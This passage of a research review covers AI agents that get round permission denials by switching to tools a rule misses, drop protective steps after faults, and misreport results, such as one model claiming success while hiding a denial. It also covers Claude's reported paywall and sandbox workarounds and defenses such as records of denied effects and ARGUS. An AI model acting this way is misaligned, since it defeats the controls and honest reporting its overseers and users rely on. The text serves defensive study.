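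The rate across all nine models was 60% for payments, slightly lower than for files, email and records. Some models varied more between domains. GPT-5.4 nano bypassed 94% of file denials but 48% of payment denials, so a test on file tools would be a poor guide to how it handles denied payments.

Prepared conversations might also exaggerate the problem, because the model inherits a history that it didn't produce. In another test, four models planned every call themselves, starting from the user's request. Among the runs that reached the denial before using the alternative tool, GPT-4o mini bypassed the denial in 91% (compared with 100% in prepared conversations), GPT-6 Luna in 77% (75%), GPT-5.4 nano in 55% (72%) and DeepSeek Flash in 13% (3%). The behavior therefore doesn't depend on the prepared history, although the exact rates do.

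When GPT-6 Luna planned its own calls, it never called an unrelated tool after a denial, so a hint placed in another tool's result reached it in none of the 102 runs with a denial. That placement is therefore less realistic, and advice inside the denial matters more in practice.

### The same behavior with real software

The researchers then repeated the experiment with working tools. They connected OpenAI's Agents SDK to the official MCP server for files and reused the earlier task, in which the user wants a customer list in an outside vendor's folder. A rule blocked the tool for moving files into that folder, and the reason given in the denial was that customer data may not go there. In half the runs, the denial also named a different tool as a hint. The researchers checked the disk to see where the file ended up.

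GPT-4o mini received the denial in all 20 of its runs. In the ten runs without the hint, it always stopped and explained to the user that a policy ruled out the move. In nine of the ten runs with the hint, the file ended up in the vendor's folder, and the model reported success to the user without mentioning the denial or the policy.

In all nine bypasses, GPT-4o mini used a third tool instead of the one the hint named. The rule covered neither tool. Lian and colleagues think the model took the hint as a sign that the goal was still reachable and found its own way to reach it. A host that blocked only the tools named in hints wouldn't have stopped any of these runs.

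The other two models in this test, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Luna, each had 20 runs under the same rule. They received the denial in only nine of those 40 runs and did not place the file in any of the nine. In the controlled study, both models bypassed more than 70% of denials that carried a hint. Nine runs, some without the hint, are too few to show that these models behave better with real tools, but they are a reason not to assume the percentages from the simulation apply to a deployed agent.

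In most of their other runs, these models never called the blocked tool. GPT-5.4 nano went straight to a tool the block didn't cover in 15 of its 20 runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 6. The file reached the folder every time. These aren't retries, because the host hadn't refused anything. In ten runs, GPT-6 Luna declined the task after reading a note in the folder about the vendor's nightly collection, before it had called any tool that writes.

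The final messages also sometimes reported failure when the agent had succeeded. In one run, GPT-6 Luna put the file in the folder and then told the user that it couldn't. A user who believed that message would have no reason to remove the file before the vendor collected it.

### Why the log looks compliant

If the invoice agent turns to email after the host refuses the $1,200 payment, the log might contain these entries:

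| Event | Host's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the payment tool for $1,200 | Denied, over the cap | No payment |
| Agent emails the accounts department and asks for the payment | Allowed, no rule covers it | Email sent |
| Agent reports to the user | No check | "The payment is being processed" |

Each decision was correct under the rules. The host enforced the cap and never executed a forbidden call, so an audit counting forbidden calls will find none. A filter for malicious instructions won't find anything either, because nobody attacked the agent and the advice was honest. The only sign of a problem is that the email is a request for the effect the host had just refused, and the log doesn't record the effects of calls.

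Looking for switches between tools isn't enough to tell a workaround from a sensible recovery. If the payment service had been down and the invoice had been for $800, emailing the accounts department could have been sensible, and the log would still show a failed payment followed by an email. An auditor has to know why the first call failed and whether the second would have the same effect. In the test with real files, the user had no reason to be suspicious, because GPT-4o mini's cheerful reports left out the denial.

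### Three explanations

Models may bypass denials because they mistake them for faults, which arrive in the same form. The study can test this because it changes only the stated reason and keeps the request, tools and hint fixed. Without the hint, all nine models switched less after a denial than after a fault, so the wording affected their behavior even though the form was identical. Confusion might still explain some bypasses. With the hint, GPT-4o mini switched at almost the same rate after denials and faults. It may have stopped distinguishing between them, or it may have given the hint more weight than the difference. Counting tool calls can't show which explanation is right.

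A model may also read the hint as permission. If a policy author writes "you can't edit this file, edit the template instead", a model that edits the template is following the policy. Most advice in real policy files is of this kind, and a model that always ignored it would be annoying to work with. This could explain some of the results when the hint is inside the denial. It is a weaker explanation for the runs in which the hint came from an unrelated tool. The same seven models bypassed 47% to 97% of denials in those runs, even though whoever wrote that tool had no authority over the policy and the hint began "If X is unavailable", which describes a fault rather than a denial.

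The second call succeeds when a rule names tools rather than effects. Of the 468 rules in the Gemini CLI files that deny shell commands, 437 match the beginning or the pattern of a command, so they cover the calls their author thought of. To separate the agent's behavior from the gap in the rule, Lian and colleagues repeated the file test with a rule that covered every tool able to write to the vendor's folder. No file reached the folder in any of the 60 runs with a denial, so the narrow rule had let the earlier attempts succeed. The hint still caused GPT-4o mini to try another tool, which it did in 10 of 10 runs after a denial with the hint and in none after a denial without it.

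The remaining explanation is that developers train models to finish tasks, so the models look for another way whenever one fails. This fits some of the results, in which models treated an unexplained failure like a fault and some found the alternative tool after a denial with no hint. Evaluations can also reward this habit. Lian and colleagues' benchmark for recovery from tool failures, Bench2Robust, includes access errors and counts switching to an equivalent tool as correct when the original path stays blocked. Switching is appropriate when a login service has broken down, but not when the agent lacks permission.

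The study can't confirm this explanation because it compared finished models and didn't vary their training. It shows that a hint causes many bypasses in these scenarios, but not why the models are so responsive to hints. An experiment could train two copies of a model, reward only one for stopping after denials, and compare them. For somebody who runs an agent today, the cause matters less than the host's control over the text of its denials and the scope of its rules. Lian and colleagues also tested defenses that change these two things.

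### Evidence from use

Models have also worked around restrictions outside experiments designed to provoke this behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behavior by Claude on real websites and servers. Two explicitly involve getting around a limit. Claude reached data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have.

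A case from the US state of Georgia is an example of the fee-related behavior. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested a token and queried a dashboard of aggregate vote counts that the state normally sells, though no person had authorized this. The harm was small, since the counts were public information and Claude didn't access or change any voter registration records. But the site issued the token when Claude asked for it, so a log of that exchange might look like ordinary access.

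Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Some involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic has notified those agencies. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

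Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July 2026. Anthropic first examined cybersecurity evaluations, then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report therefore shows that the behavior occurs, but readers can't use it to estimate how often. The review continues and now includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude and environments in which it trains Claude with internet access.

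The restrictions in these cases also differ from a host's denial. A website's owner sets a fee, and a limit in a fetching tool may be purely technical. If Claude thought such a limit was a technical obstacle, looking for another way was a reasonable mistake. The cases are good evidence that capable models get around restrictions during ordinary tasks, but much weaker evidence of what they do after a "denied by policy" message.

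Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives another example of models using existing gaps. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of". None led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. Similarly, GPT-4o mini used a tool that the rule had missed in the file test.

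Anthropic's account partly supports the explanation from training. The company acknowledges that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). But insufficient training in when to stop is not quite the same as too much training to finish. The first would call for more examples of agents that stop at a restriction, and the second for a change in what developers reward.

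### The strongest models

Lian and colleagues tested nine low-cost models and switched off reasoning for three of them (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash). They tested no models from Anthropic or Google and none of OpenAI's larger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which made the fewest duplicate calls in Li's benchmark. A stronger model that reasons before it acts might notice that a hint doesn't apply to a denial, but it might also be better at finding a path that the rules don't cover.

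Among the tested models, newer versions didn't consistently bypass more or fewer denials than older ones. Kimi K3 bypassed 17%, compared with 88% for the older Kimi K2.6, but GPT-6 Luna bypassed 75%, compared with 46% for the older GPT-5.6 Luna. Anyone who changes the model behind an agent should therefore measure the bypass rate again.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, under enforced restrictions. They ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks at three levels of restriction, with three trials each. At the strictest level, the agents could reach only approved network addresses, could write only to a small part of the file system and had no administrator rights.

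Some agents retried blocked actions, some looked for another route and some gave up. Under the strictest policy, all twelve cost more to run, and their task completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least, but its cost per task rose by 167%, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 5, whose completion rate fell the most. Most of the additional failures came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong solution, and few from agents stopping early. These figures don't support a ranking of the agents, because there were only three trials per task and no confidence intervals.

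Persistence was often the right response in this test. For 32 of the 89 tasks, the benchmark's own solution failed under the strictest policy, but the researchers could write another that complied. An agent that gave up at the first error would have failed tasks it could have completed within the rules. Davidovich and colleagues show that strong models often keep going when something blocks them. But each limit appeared as an ordinary operating-system failure, and the agents were never told that a policy had refused anything, so we can't tell from this test whether the same models would stop at an explicit denial.

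The only available rate for a strong model in use comes from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It reports that monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). But this is a share of all completions, and most don't follow a refusal. If one in a thousand did, a rate just under 0.01% could mean the model got around almost a tenth of refusals.

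## Making a refusal hold across later attempts

A host can stop an agent from working around a refusal by blocking the effect as well as the specific tool call. Lian and colleagues call this effect-level denial. For example, if the host refuses to let an agent put a customer list in an outside vendor's folder, it also refuses any later call in that session that would put the list there, whichever tool the agent uses.

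Let Dₜ be the set of effects that the host has denied up to step t. The requirement is that

effects(c) ∩ Dₜ = ∅ for every call c that the host executes after step t

To enforce this, the host keeps D as a list and handles each proposed call in four steps:

1. It works out the call's effect from the tool, the arguments and the current state.
2. If the effect is on the list, it refuses the call and returns the original denial.
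3. If not, it applies its ordinary permission rules. If they forbid the effect, it refuses the call and adds the effect to the list.
4. If the rules allow the call, it runs the tool. A fault adds nothing to the list, so the agent can still try another tool.

In step 3, the host should add an effect to the list only if the policy forbids the effect itself. If the invoice agent tries to pay before checking the supplier, the host refuses that attempt, but the policy permits the payment once the check is done. Adding the payment to the list would stop the agent from paying after the check.

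### Rules about tools and rules about effects

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a customer list to an outside consultant, but company policy forbids giving customer data to outsiders. The administrator's only rule stops the file-sharing tool from sharing the list outside the company. The table compares that rule alone with the same rule plus a record of denied effects.

| Agent's calls, in order | Rule on the sharing tool | Same rule plus the record |
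|---|---|---|
| Share the list with the consultant | Refused | Refused, and the host records the effect |
| Share it again | Refused | Refused |
| Email the list to the consultant | Runs | Refused |
| Copy the list to a folder the consultant can open | Runs | Refused, if the host knows who can open the folder |
| Email the list to a colleague | Runs | Runs |
| Email the consultant a meeting time | Runs | Runs |

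The record helps only after the host has denied a call. If the agent had emailed the list first, the host would have had no denial on record and would have let the email go out. In Lian and colleagues' test with real files, two models often copied the customer list without first trying the blocked tool.

The broader rule in that test, which covered every tool able to write to the folder, kept the file out in all 60 runs. GPT-5.4 nano immediately tried to copy the file in 12 of its 20 runs and GPT-6 Luna in 8, and the host refused each time. The rule also didn't interfere with ordinary recovery. When a simulated storage fault replaced the policy, the three models in the test completed the task in 7 to 10 of every 10 runs.

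Listing every tool is hard, though. One author of a public policy file reported that an earlier list of forbidden commands had let through 94 of the author's own 145 test cases.

A host needs a record of refusals even if its rules can catch a forbidden effect on the first call, because some refusals don't come from a rule. If a user rejects a request to share a file with a consultant, the host can stop the agent from emailing the file a minute later only if it recorded the refusal. A refusal is also a reason for the host to look more closely at calls it would otherwise allow, such as an email to the same consultant with an attachment it can't identify.

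### Comparing the defenses

Lian and colleagues tested several defenses in their simulated scenarios, using GPT-4o mini, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In every run, the first call failed and the failure message included a hint naming another tool. The table shows the share of high-risk denials that the agents bypassed and the share of faults they recovered from on ordinary requests. A good defense lowers the first figure without lowering the second.

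| Defense | High-risk denials bypassed | Faults recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove advice from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
| Remove advice from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Record denied effects | 0% | 81% |
| Remove advice from denials and record denied effects | 0% | 82% |
| Typed denial | 44% | 77% |
| System-prompt rule | 39% | 71% |
| Same rule, plus permission to recover from faults | 46% | 80% |
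| Guard model | 7% | 9% |

Removing advice from denials is easy and accounts for most of the improvement. The host can distinguish a denial from a fault without interpreting any text. The remaining 18% comes from agents that find the other tool by themselves. But the host can remove advice only from denials that it writes. If an outside service checks permissions and returns a refusal with a hint in the same message, the host may not be able to identify it as a refusal. Lian and colleagues therefore want tool developers to leave recovery advice out of their own authorization errors.

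The typed denial stated the decision, what it prohibited, and that the ban applied to every tool until the session ended. It also moved the hint to a separate field, which the system prompt said did not grant permission. With these changes, GPT-6 Luna's bypass rate fell from 72% to 26%, but GPT-4o mini's stayed at 96%.

The system-prompt rule forbade agents from reaching a denied result another way. It also made them more hesitant after faults, and when the researchers added explicit permission to recover from faults, bypasses rose again.

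The guard, a second model that reviewed each call after the failure, blocked 90% of calls after denials and 88% after faults, so it hardly distinguished between the two. This is weak evidence against guard models in general, because the guard was GPT-4o mini, which had the highest bypass rate as an agent. A stronger guard might do better, particularly if the host indicated whether the earlier failure was a denial.

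The record's 0% result follows from its design. Each scenario had one alternative tool, and the researchers had already written a test for whether a call to that tool would produce the denied effect. The host used the same test to decide what to refuse, so a bypass was impossible. Every run also began with a failed call, so the gap with direct copies couldn't appear.

The experiment did measure how often keeping a record led the host to refuse a call wrongly, which never happened in 516 runs with faults. After denials, the host had to refuse a further call in 61% of runs with the hint and 15% without it. This is a good reason to leave out the hint as well as keep a record, because any real record will sometimes fail to recognize an effect, and about four times as many runs depend on the record when the hint is present.

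### Recognizing a forbidden effect

A real host has no ready-made test for each effect, so it needs a common way to describe calls that look different. *AIRGuard* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, describes each call by its capability, its target, its expected effect and the resource that led the agent to propose it. In the example, sharing and emailing the list could both have the capability "send outside the company" and the target "customer list", so one rule would cover both.

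*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) deals with agents that can do the same thing through different interfaces. It requires people to supply and audit a translation from calls to effects for each family of effects. Two actions match only if they translate to the same effect and would change the system's state in the same way. The software rejects any action it can't interpret unambiguously. This is safe, but an agent with a general shell tool would probably have many actions rejected.

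A host should be strict when matching new calls to earlier approvals and broad when matching them to earlier denials. If it wrongly treats two payments as the same, an approval for one can let the other through, whereas a denial of one only blocks the other unnecessarily. Joshi describes the same split for shell commands, with a strict reading to approve a command and a permissive reading to refuse it. Xu and colleagues' conversion rules for approvals recognized nearly all equivalent calls, but only for a fixed set of known tools. Their test also used pairs of calls, not agents looking for a way around a denial.

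Three kinds of workaround would be hard to catch even with a good translation:

- **Splitting.** After the host refuses a $1,200 payment, the agent can propose two payments of $600. Neither has the denied effect, so the host must add them up.
- **Copying.** The agent can save the customer list under a new name and share the copy. The host must then know that the new file contains the same data.
- **Asking a person.** An email to the accounts department moves no money until somebody acts on it. To recognize the effect, the host has to understand the email and predict the response.

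*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of denied effects for each session, listed by capability and target. Fixed rules handle exact repeats and clearly destructive equivalents. If a call to a different tool might have a denied effect, the system sends it to a reviewer, a language model that investigates with read-only tools. Another model can flag a call as a follow-up to an earlier refusal, but the flag only triggers this review.

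The test of ClawSentry used malicious add-on packages, with Codex and GPT-5.4 as the agent. Attacks succeeded in 12.73% of runs with the full system and 19.30% without the record and its follow-up checks. This is the expected direction, but the percentages correspond to about 7 of 55 runs and 11 of 57, so the difference could easily be noise. Task success was slightly higher without the record (29.82% compared with 25.45%), but that difference is also only a few runs. The attacks weren't designed to get around ClawSentry's rules, and the test didn't include honest agents that follow a hint.

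The record also has to last as long as the refusal. Lian and colleagues define effect-level denial for one session, and ClawSentry's record is also limited to one session. If somebody restarts the workflow in a new session, or the agent delegates the task to another agent with its own session, the record may be empty. Storing the record with the task would fix this, much as CapLease's ledger keeps approvals across restarts. The host would then need to remove entries when the policy changes.

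### Feedback that helps an agent comply

Many denials are for actions the policy allows under some condition. In those cases, the agent should meet the condition and try again, which is easier if the denial lists what is missing.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how much this helps. Their system checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A policy consists of permits, requirements and forbids:

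allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

They proved that the checking code follows this definition. The proof can't show that the policy is right or that the host's data are accurate.

The agents attempted tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact a shop, an airline or a phone company. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under every condition. With a bare denial, the agent was told only that the call had not run. Feedback added the rule that had failed and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

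| Result | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later completed within the rules | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback reduced pointless repetition, and the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02). Task success also rose, but this could be chance (p = 0.13). Without any guard, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks but made at least 33 state-changing calls that the policy forbids. With the guard, no forbidden call ran, whether or not the agents received feedback.

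Many of the denied actions had no legitimate next attempt, which helps explain the low recovery rate of 9.1%. For example, hundreds of the blocked tool calls came from phone-company agents that tried to use tools on the customer's own device. The more serious limits are that all five models belong to one family, most are small, and each task ran only once per condition.

Sankar and colleagues also tried having the software correct the call. Given a denied call with arguments x, it searches a finite set of edits for an x′ that satisfies

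EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow

EditOK defines which changes preserve what the user wanted, and D is the permission check. The search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the edit changed the refund destination to the original payment method. The search ran on stored denials after the tasks had ended, so no agent received a correction.

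The definition of EditOK matters because an edited payment can satisfy a spending cap without completing the task. In one of the paper's examples, an account has already spent 60 of its 100 units, and the search reduces a proposed payment of 70 to 40. This is fine if the task allows a smaller amount. For the invoice agent, reducing a $1,200 payment to $1,000 would satisfy the cap but leave the supplier $200 short.

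### Retrying with the reason for the denial

In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tested feedback under attack. They adapted Data Flow Control, a database method that restricts which records may contribute to a result. Their version stores the agent's prompts, tool calls and results as tables, and checks where the values in each new call came from. In one task, the agent must buy a T-shirt the user has bought before, so the product number must come from the user's order history. If the agent takes a number from an email advertisement, the host blocks the purchase.

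Each policy can specify a retry message. The host returns the condition that failed, an explanation such as "Buy shirt from order history", and the tables that contain acceptable values. The model then writes a database query that selects the arguments from those tables. The host checks the query's result and its origin before it runs the tool.

The researchers compared three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, a benchmark with hidden malicious instructions, using Qwen3 235B. The policies were otherwise identical.

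| After a violation | Change in task success, compared with no defense | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2% | About 0% |
| Return a generic violation message and continue | −10.5% | About 0% |
| Return the specific condition and continue | +6.5% | About 0% |

Attack success was the same in all three cases because the policies blocked the attacks regardless of the message. The message affected only whether the agent finished its proper task. This is the best evidence here for specific feedback, since only the message differed between the cases.

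The gain may be smaller for a company with one fixed set of rules. Here, a language model wrote policies and messages for each task from the user's request, so a message like the one about the shirt also reminds the agent what it was asked to do. Fixed rules couldn't give such specific reminders. Generated policies can also be too strict. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, they blocked some safe actions, so Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks.

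Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they added feedback to CapLease. Agents safely completed 9 of 100 attacked tasks without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to make a new plan. That still left 45 tasks unfinished, so feedback does not replace a person who can take over. On a separate set of 35 tasks, none of the versions allowed an unsafe effect.

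### Why some advice helps and other advice harms

These results seem to contradict Lian and colleagues, who found that one sentence of advice in a denial led most models to bypass the denial, but the two kinds of advice differ. "Ask the customer to confirm" points the agent to a condition under which the policy permits the action, while "Email the file instead" gives it another way to produce an effect that the policy forbids.

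Before including a suggestion in a denial, a policy author can check whether the host would permit the effect if the agent followed it. The invoice agent may pay after checking the supplier, so the denial should include that step. No tool may give the customer list to the consultant, so that denial shouldn't mention other tools.

The studies also differ in whether a policy covers the agent's next call. LeanGuard and Data Flow Control check that call against the same policy, so bad advice usually leads only to another blocked call. In Lian and colleagues' undefended runs, no rule covered the other tool, and bad advice led directly to the forbidden effect. Advice is therefore much safer when the host can enforce its policy on whatever the agent tries next. None of these studies tested both kinds of advice on the same tasks, so this explanation is inferred from their designs.

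Some rules are hard to classify. The τ²-bench policies in LeanGuard express every prohibition as a requirement, including the one against canceling a non-refundable ticket. If the denial stated only that the ticket must be refundable, an agent might exchange it for a refundable one and then cancel that. This could be good service or a loophole, depending on what the airline intended. The policy author should mark which conditions an agent may try to satisfy, because the host can't infer that from the rule.

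### Stop, ask, skip or retry

An agent that can't immediately satisfy a rule has four reasonable responses:

| Response | When it fits | What happens to the recorded denial |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Nobody in the conversation can permit the effect | It stays |
| Ask for permission | The user has authority to grant it | It stays until the user answers |
| Skip that part | The rest of the task is still useful | It stays |
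| Retry | Somebody with authority has granted permission | The host removes only what the new permission covers |

If a user permits something the host previously refused and the host doesn't update its record of refusals, it will refuse the retry as well. If the host clears the whole record, that one permission can allow other denied effects too. The permission must also come from someone entitled to grant it. For example, a user who needs a second approver for a payment can't remove that requirement by typing "yes".

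AC4A, the permission framework by Sharma and Grossman, has four modes for handling a denial. In Ask mode, the agent requests the missing permission. In Skip mode, it proposes a way to avoid the protected resource or asks the user how to proceed. In Infer mode, a language model drafts the missing permission and the user decides whether to grant it. In YOLO mode, the model drafts the permission, the system grants it without asking, and the agent retries until the call works.

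Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the safest when users create permissions by hand. In YOLO mode, a denial in effect only delays the call. They describe this mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or where a log is enough.

Skip mode needs a clear limit on workarounds. An agent can reasonably look for another meeting time that doesn't require access to a private calendar, but getting the same calendar entries from another tool bypasses the refusal. AC4A can often block this because its permissions apply to resources and cover both APIs and web pages. However, parts of a web page that the configuration doesn't mention need no permission, so an agent could still get the entries there if the configuration is incomplete.

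In Ask mode, AC4A's dashboard shows which part of the required permission is missing. If an agent needs to edit October 15 and 16 but has permission only for the 15th, the dashboard can show that only the 16th is missing, which helps the user avoid granting the whole month. This precision depends on the application's own code, which may list the full requirement even when the user has already granted part of it.

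Joshi recommends that the host refuse immediately if nobody is available to answer, and give that as the reason. The invoice agent could then continue with other invoices and report the one that needs approval. Joshi also suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals, but doesn't specify how many because a low limit would cut off legitimate alternatives. It would make sense to count repeated attempts at a forbidden effect separately from attempts to meet a condition.

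### What a refusal message should contain

Besides naming its source and stating that the action didn't happen, as Joshi recommends, a refusal should make clear whether the agent can do anything to make the action permissible. If the effect is forbidden, the message should name the effect and state that the refusal covers other tools too. These messages would suit the invoice agent:

| Reason for the refusal | Message to the agent |
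|---|---|
| The payment is over the limit | "Company policy refused this payment. No money moved. Do not pay this invoice in parts or request payment through another tool. Tell the user." |
| The agent hasn't checked the supplier | "The payment did not run because the supplier check is missing. Check the supplier, then submit the payment again." |
| Nobody can approve the payment | "The payment did not run because it needs the user's approval and nobody is available. Leave it unpaid and report it." |

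The host's message to the model has to be accurate. Joshi describes hosts that start harmless read-only tools before the model's reply is complete, and then tell the model that a call didn't run when it did. The same mistake with a payment could cause a duplicate. Joshi also describes a host that shuts down while an approval request is open and records that the user refused. A host that kept a record of denied effects would block an action that nobody had rejected.

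Better wording probably has a limited effect. In the test of typed denials, the new fields alone lowered the high-risk bypass rate from 63% to 57%. Adding the explanation in the system prompt lowered it to 44%, or to 48% without the scope. All of these denials still contained the hint, and Lian and colleagues didn't test the fuller wording without it. We therefore don't know whether a message like the first one in the table would reduce the 18% of bypasses that remain when the hint is removed.

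The host should also show the refusal to the user directly, because the agent may leave it out of its report, as GPT-4o mini did in the test with real files. The user would then at least know that the company's policy had forbidden the request, even if the host failed to recognize the workaround.

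## Safeguards lost when a protective step fails

An agent can also lose a safeguard when no rule has blocked an action. Many tasks include a protective step before a risky action, such as scanning a file before uploading it, backing up a file before editing it, or checking access before querying a database. If that step fails, the agent can retry it, get the same protection another way, stop, or continue without the protection. Continuing without the protection often completes the task, so it can look like a successful recovery.

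After a scanner failure, unlike after a denial, the agent may look for another way to upload the file. But the upload was acceptable only with a scan, and uploading the file unscanned is just as risky when the scanner is broken.

Suppose the invoice agent receives an $800 invoice, and the tool that checks the supplier times out. Whether the agent can still pay depends on how the company requires the check.

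| How the company requires the check | What happens after the timeout |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the agent's prompt | The agent can pay, because the host doesn't enforce the instruction |
| A host rule that the agent must have called the checking tool | The agent can pay, because it did call the tool |
| A host rule that the payment tool needs a successful check | The host refuses the payment, but the agent can request it by email |
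| A host rule that paying this supplier by any tool needs a successful check | The host refuses every call that it recognizes as a payment |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make because a log of tool calls also includes the failed check. The user may not catch it either, because an approval prompt that shows only the supplier and the amount gives them no reason to suspect that the check never finished.

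### How often agents drop the safeguard

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured this with seven models and twelve tasks, four each for editing files, uploading files and querying databases. Every task explicitly required some protection that the host did not enforce. The agents ran without faults, with faults at random points, or with faults in the protective step. Of the 756 runs, 747 ended normally. The researchers judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries, not by the agent's report.

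| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Lost protection | Lost it after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 84 | 0 |
| Random faults | 247 | 92 | 9 |
| Faults in the protective step | 249 | 123 | 41 |

The agents dropped the safeguard after a fault in 16.5% of runs when the protective step failed, compared with 3.6% when faults were random. Part of this gap arises because the agents encountered faults at different rates in the two conditions. They dropped it most often in database queries (22% of runs with a fault in the protective step) and least often in file edits (10%).

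Excluding losses that followed a fault, 84, 83 and 82 runs lost protection in the three conditions. So about a third of runs in each condition lost protection for some other reason, and faults added to that number. This supports the claim that faults cause agents to drop safeguards, but in these tests agents more often ignored the safeguard without a fault causing them to.

The seven models behaved very differently. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with a fault in the protective step. Qwen Plus lost protection 58 percentage points more often with a fault than without one. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but only because it acted without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted only losses after faults. These rates may not apply to the strongest current models, since none of them were tested.

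In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. A test that scores only completion would count those runs as successful recoveries. A user would probably see nothing wrong, since the edited file or query result can be what they asked for.

Ma and colleagues present this as a security threat because an attacker who can make a protective service fail may cause the agent to take an unprotected action without changing the agent's instructions or tools. An ordinary outage has the same effect without any attacker.

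### Whether clearer error messages help

An agent might carry on because the error message left it unsure whether the protection was in place. Ma and colleagues tested this in another 1,296 runs with four of the models, varying the wording of the failure, the number of failures and the evidence available to the agent.

The wording of the status message made little difference. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the message reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. The researchers also gave agents a signed record from the host and a tool to verify it. This reduced DeepSeek Flash's safeguard losses from 6 of 36 runs to none when the status was unknown, but GPT-4o mini's stayed at about a third. In 68 runs, agents continued toward an unprotected action after the verification tool had correctly reported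 that the protection was missing.

DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the safeguard more often when the protective service could fail more times. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping the safeguard in 13, 10 and 11 runs. In all 11 of those runs under the three-failure setting, it abandoned the safeguard after the first failure.

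In every loss in this experiment, the model chose the unprotected action after it had received the error, rather than issuing it alongside the protective step. A clearer error message therefore can't be the whole solution.

### How ARGUS keeps the requirement in force

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, moves the requirement out of the agent's plan and into the host. However often the agent changes its plan, the conditions on the final action stay the same. These conditions, called obligations, come from a contract that the host's operator defines.

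For a proposed action aₜ in state sₜ, the contract P gives a set of obligations O(P, aₜ, sₜ). The host compares them with its evidence Eₜ to find the ones still outstanding:

Uₜ = { o ∈ O(P, aₜ, sₜ) : o has no valid evidence in Eₜ for the state sₜ }

The action may run only if Uₜ is empty. A fault in the scanner can leave an obligation outstanding, but can't remove it from O. If the agent already has authorization for an upload when the scanner fails, the authorization still counts and only the scan is outstanding.

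Evidence applies to one version of one resource. For an upload, it covers the user, the file's path, a digest of its contents and the destination. If the agent edits the file after the scan, the digest no longer matches and the file needs another scan. For an edit, ARGUS checks for an identical copy of the original file, whichever tool made it, so an agent can use an ordinary copying tool when the backup service is down. A rule that named the backup service would forbid this.

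An agent can also submit a replacement plan, which ARGUS tests before running it:

1. It copies the relevant files and evidence into an isolated environment.
2. It goes through the plan step by step, checks the obligations on each step, and simulates the result.
3. If any step fails or has an outstanding obligation, it rejects the plan.
4. If every step passes, it issues an identifier that works once and only for the state it tested.

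In this test, a plan keeps the original file only if it copies it before making the edit. A plan that edits first saves only the new version, yet it uses the same two tools and also leaves a file that looks like a backup. Both plans would therefore pass a check of tool names or of whether a backup exists at the end.

The state can change between the test and the action, so ARGUS checks it again just before each effect. If it has changed, ARGUS rejects the plan as out of date. Ordinary tool calls go through the same check, so an agent can't avoid it by not submitting a plan. If a step fails, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports what has already happened.

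For the invoice agent, the obligation would be that the supplier's name and bank account match the company's records. The evidence would be a successful comparison of that name and account with the current records. If the checking tool is down, the agent could make the same comparison with a read-only search of the supplier database, provided the host accepts the search as evidence. An email in the supplier's name confirming the account number wouldn't count, because a fraudster could have sent it.

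### Blocking alone and blocking with help

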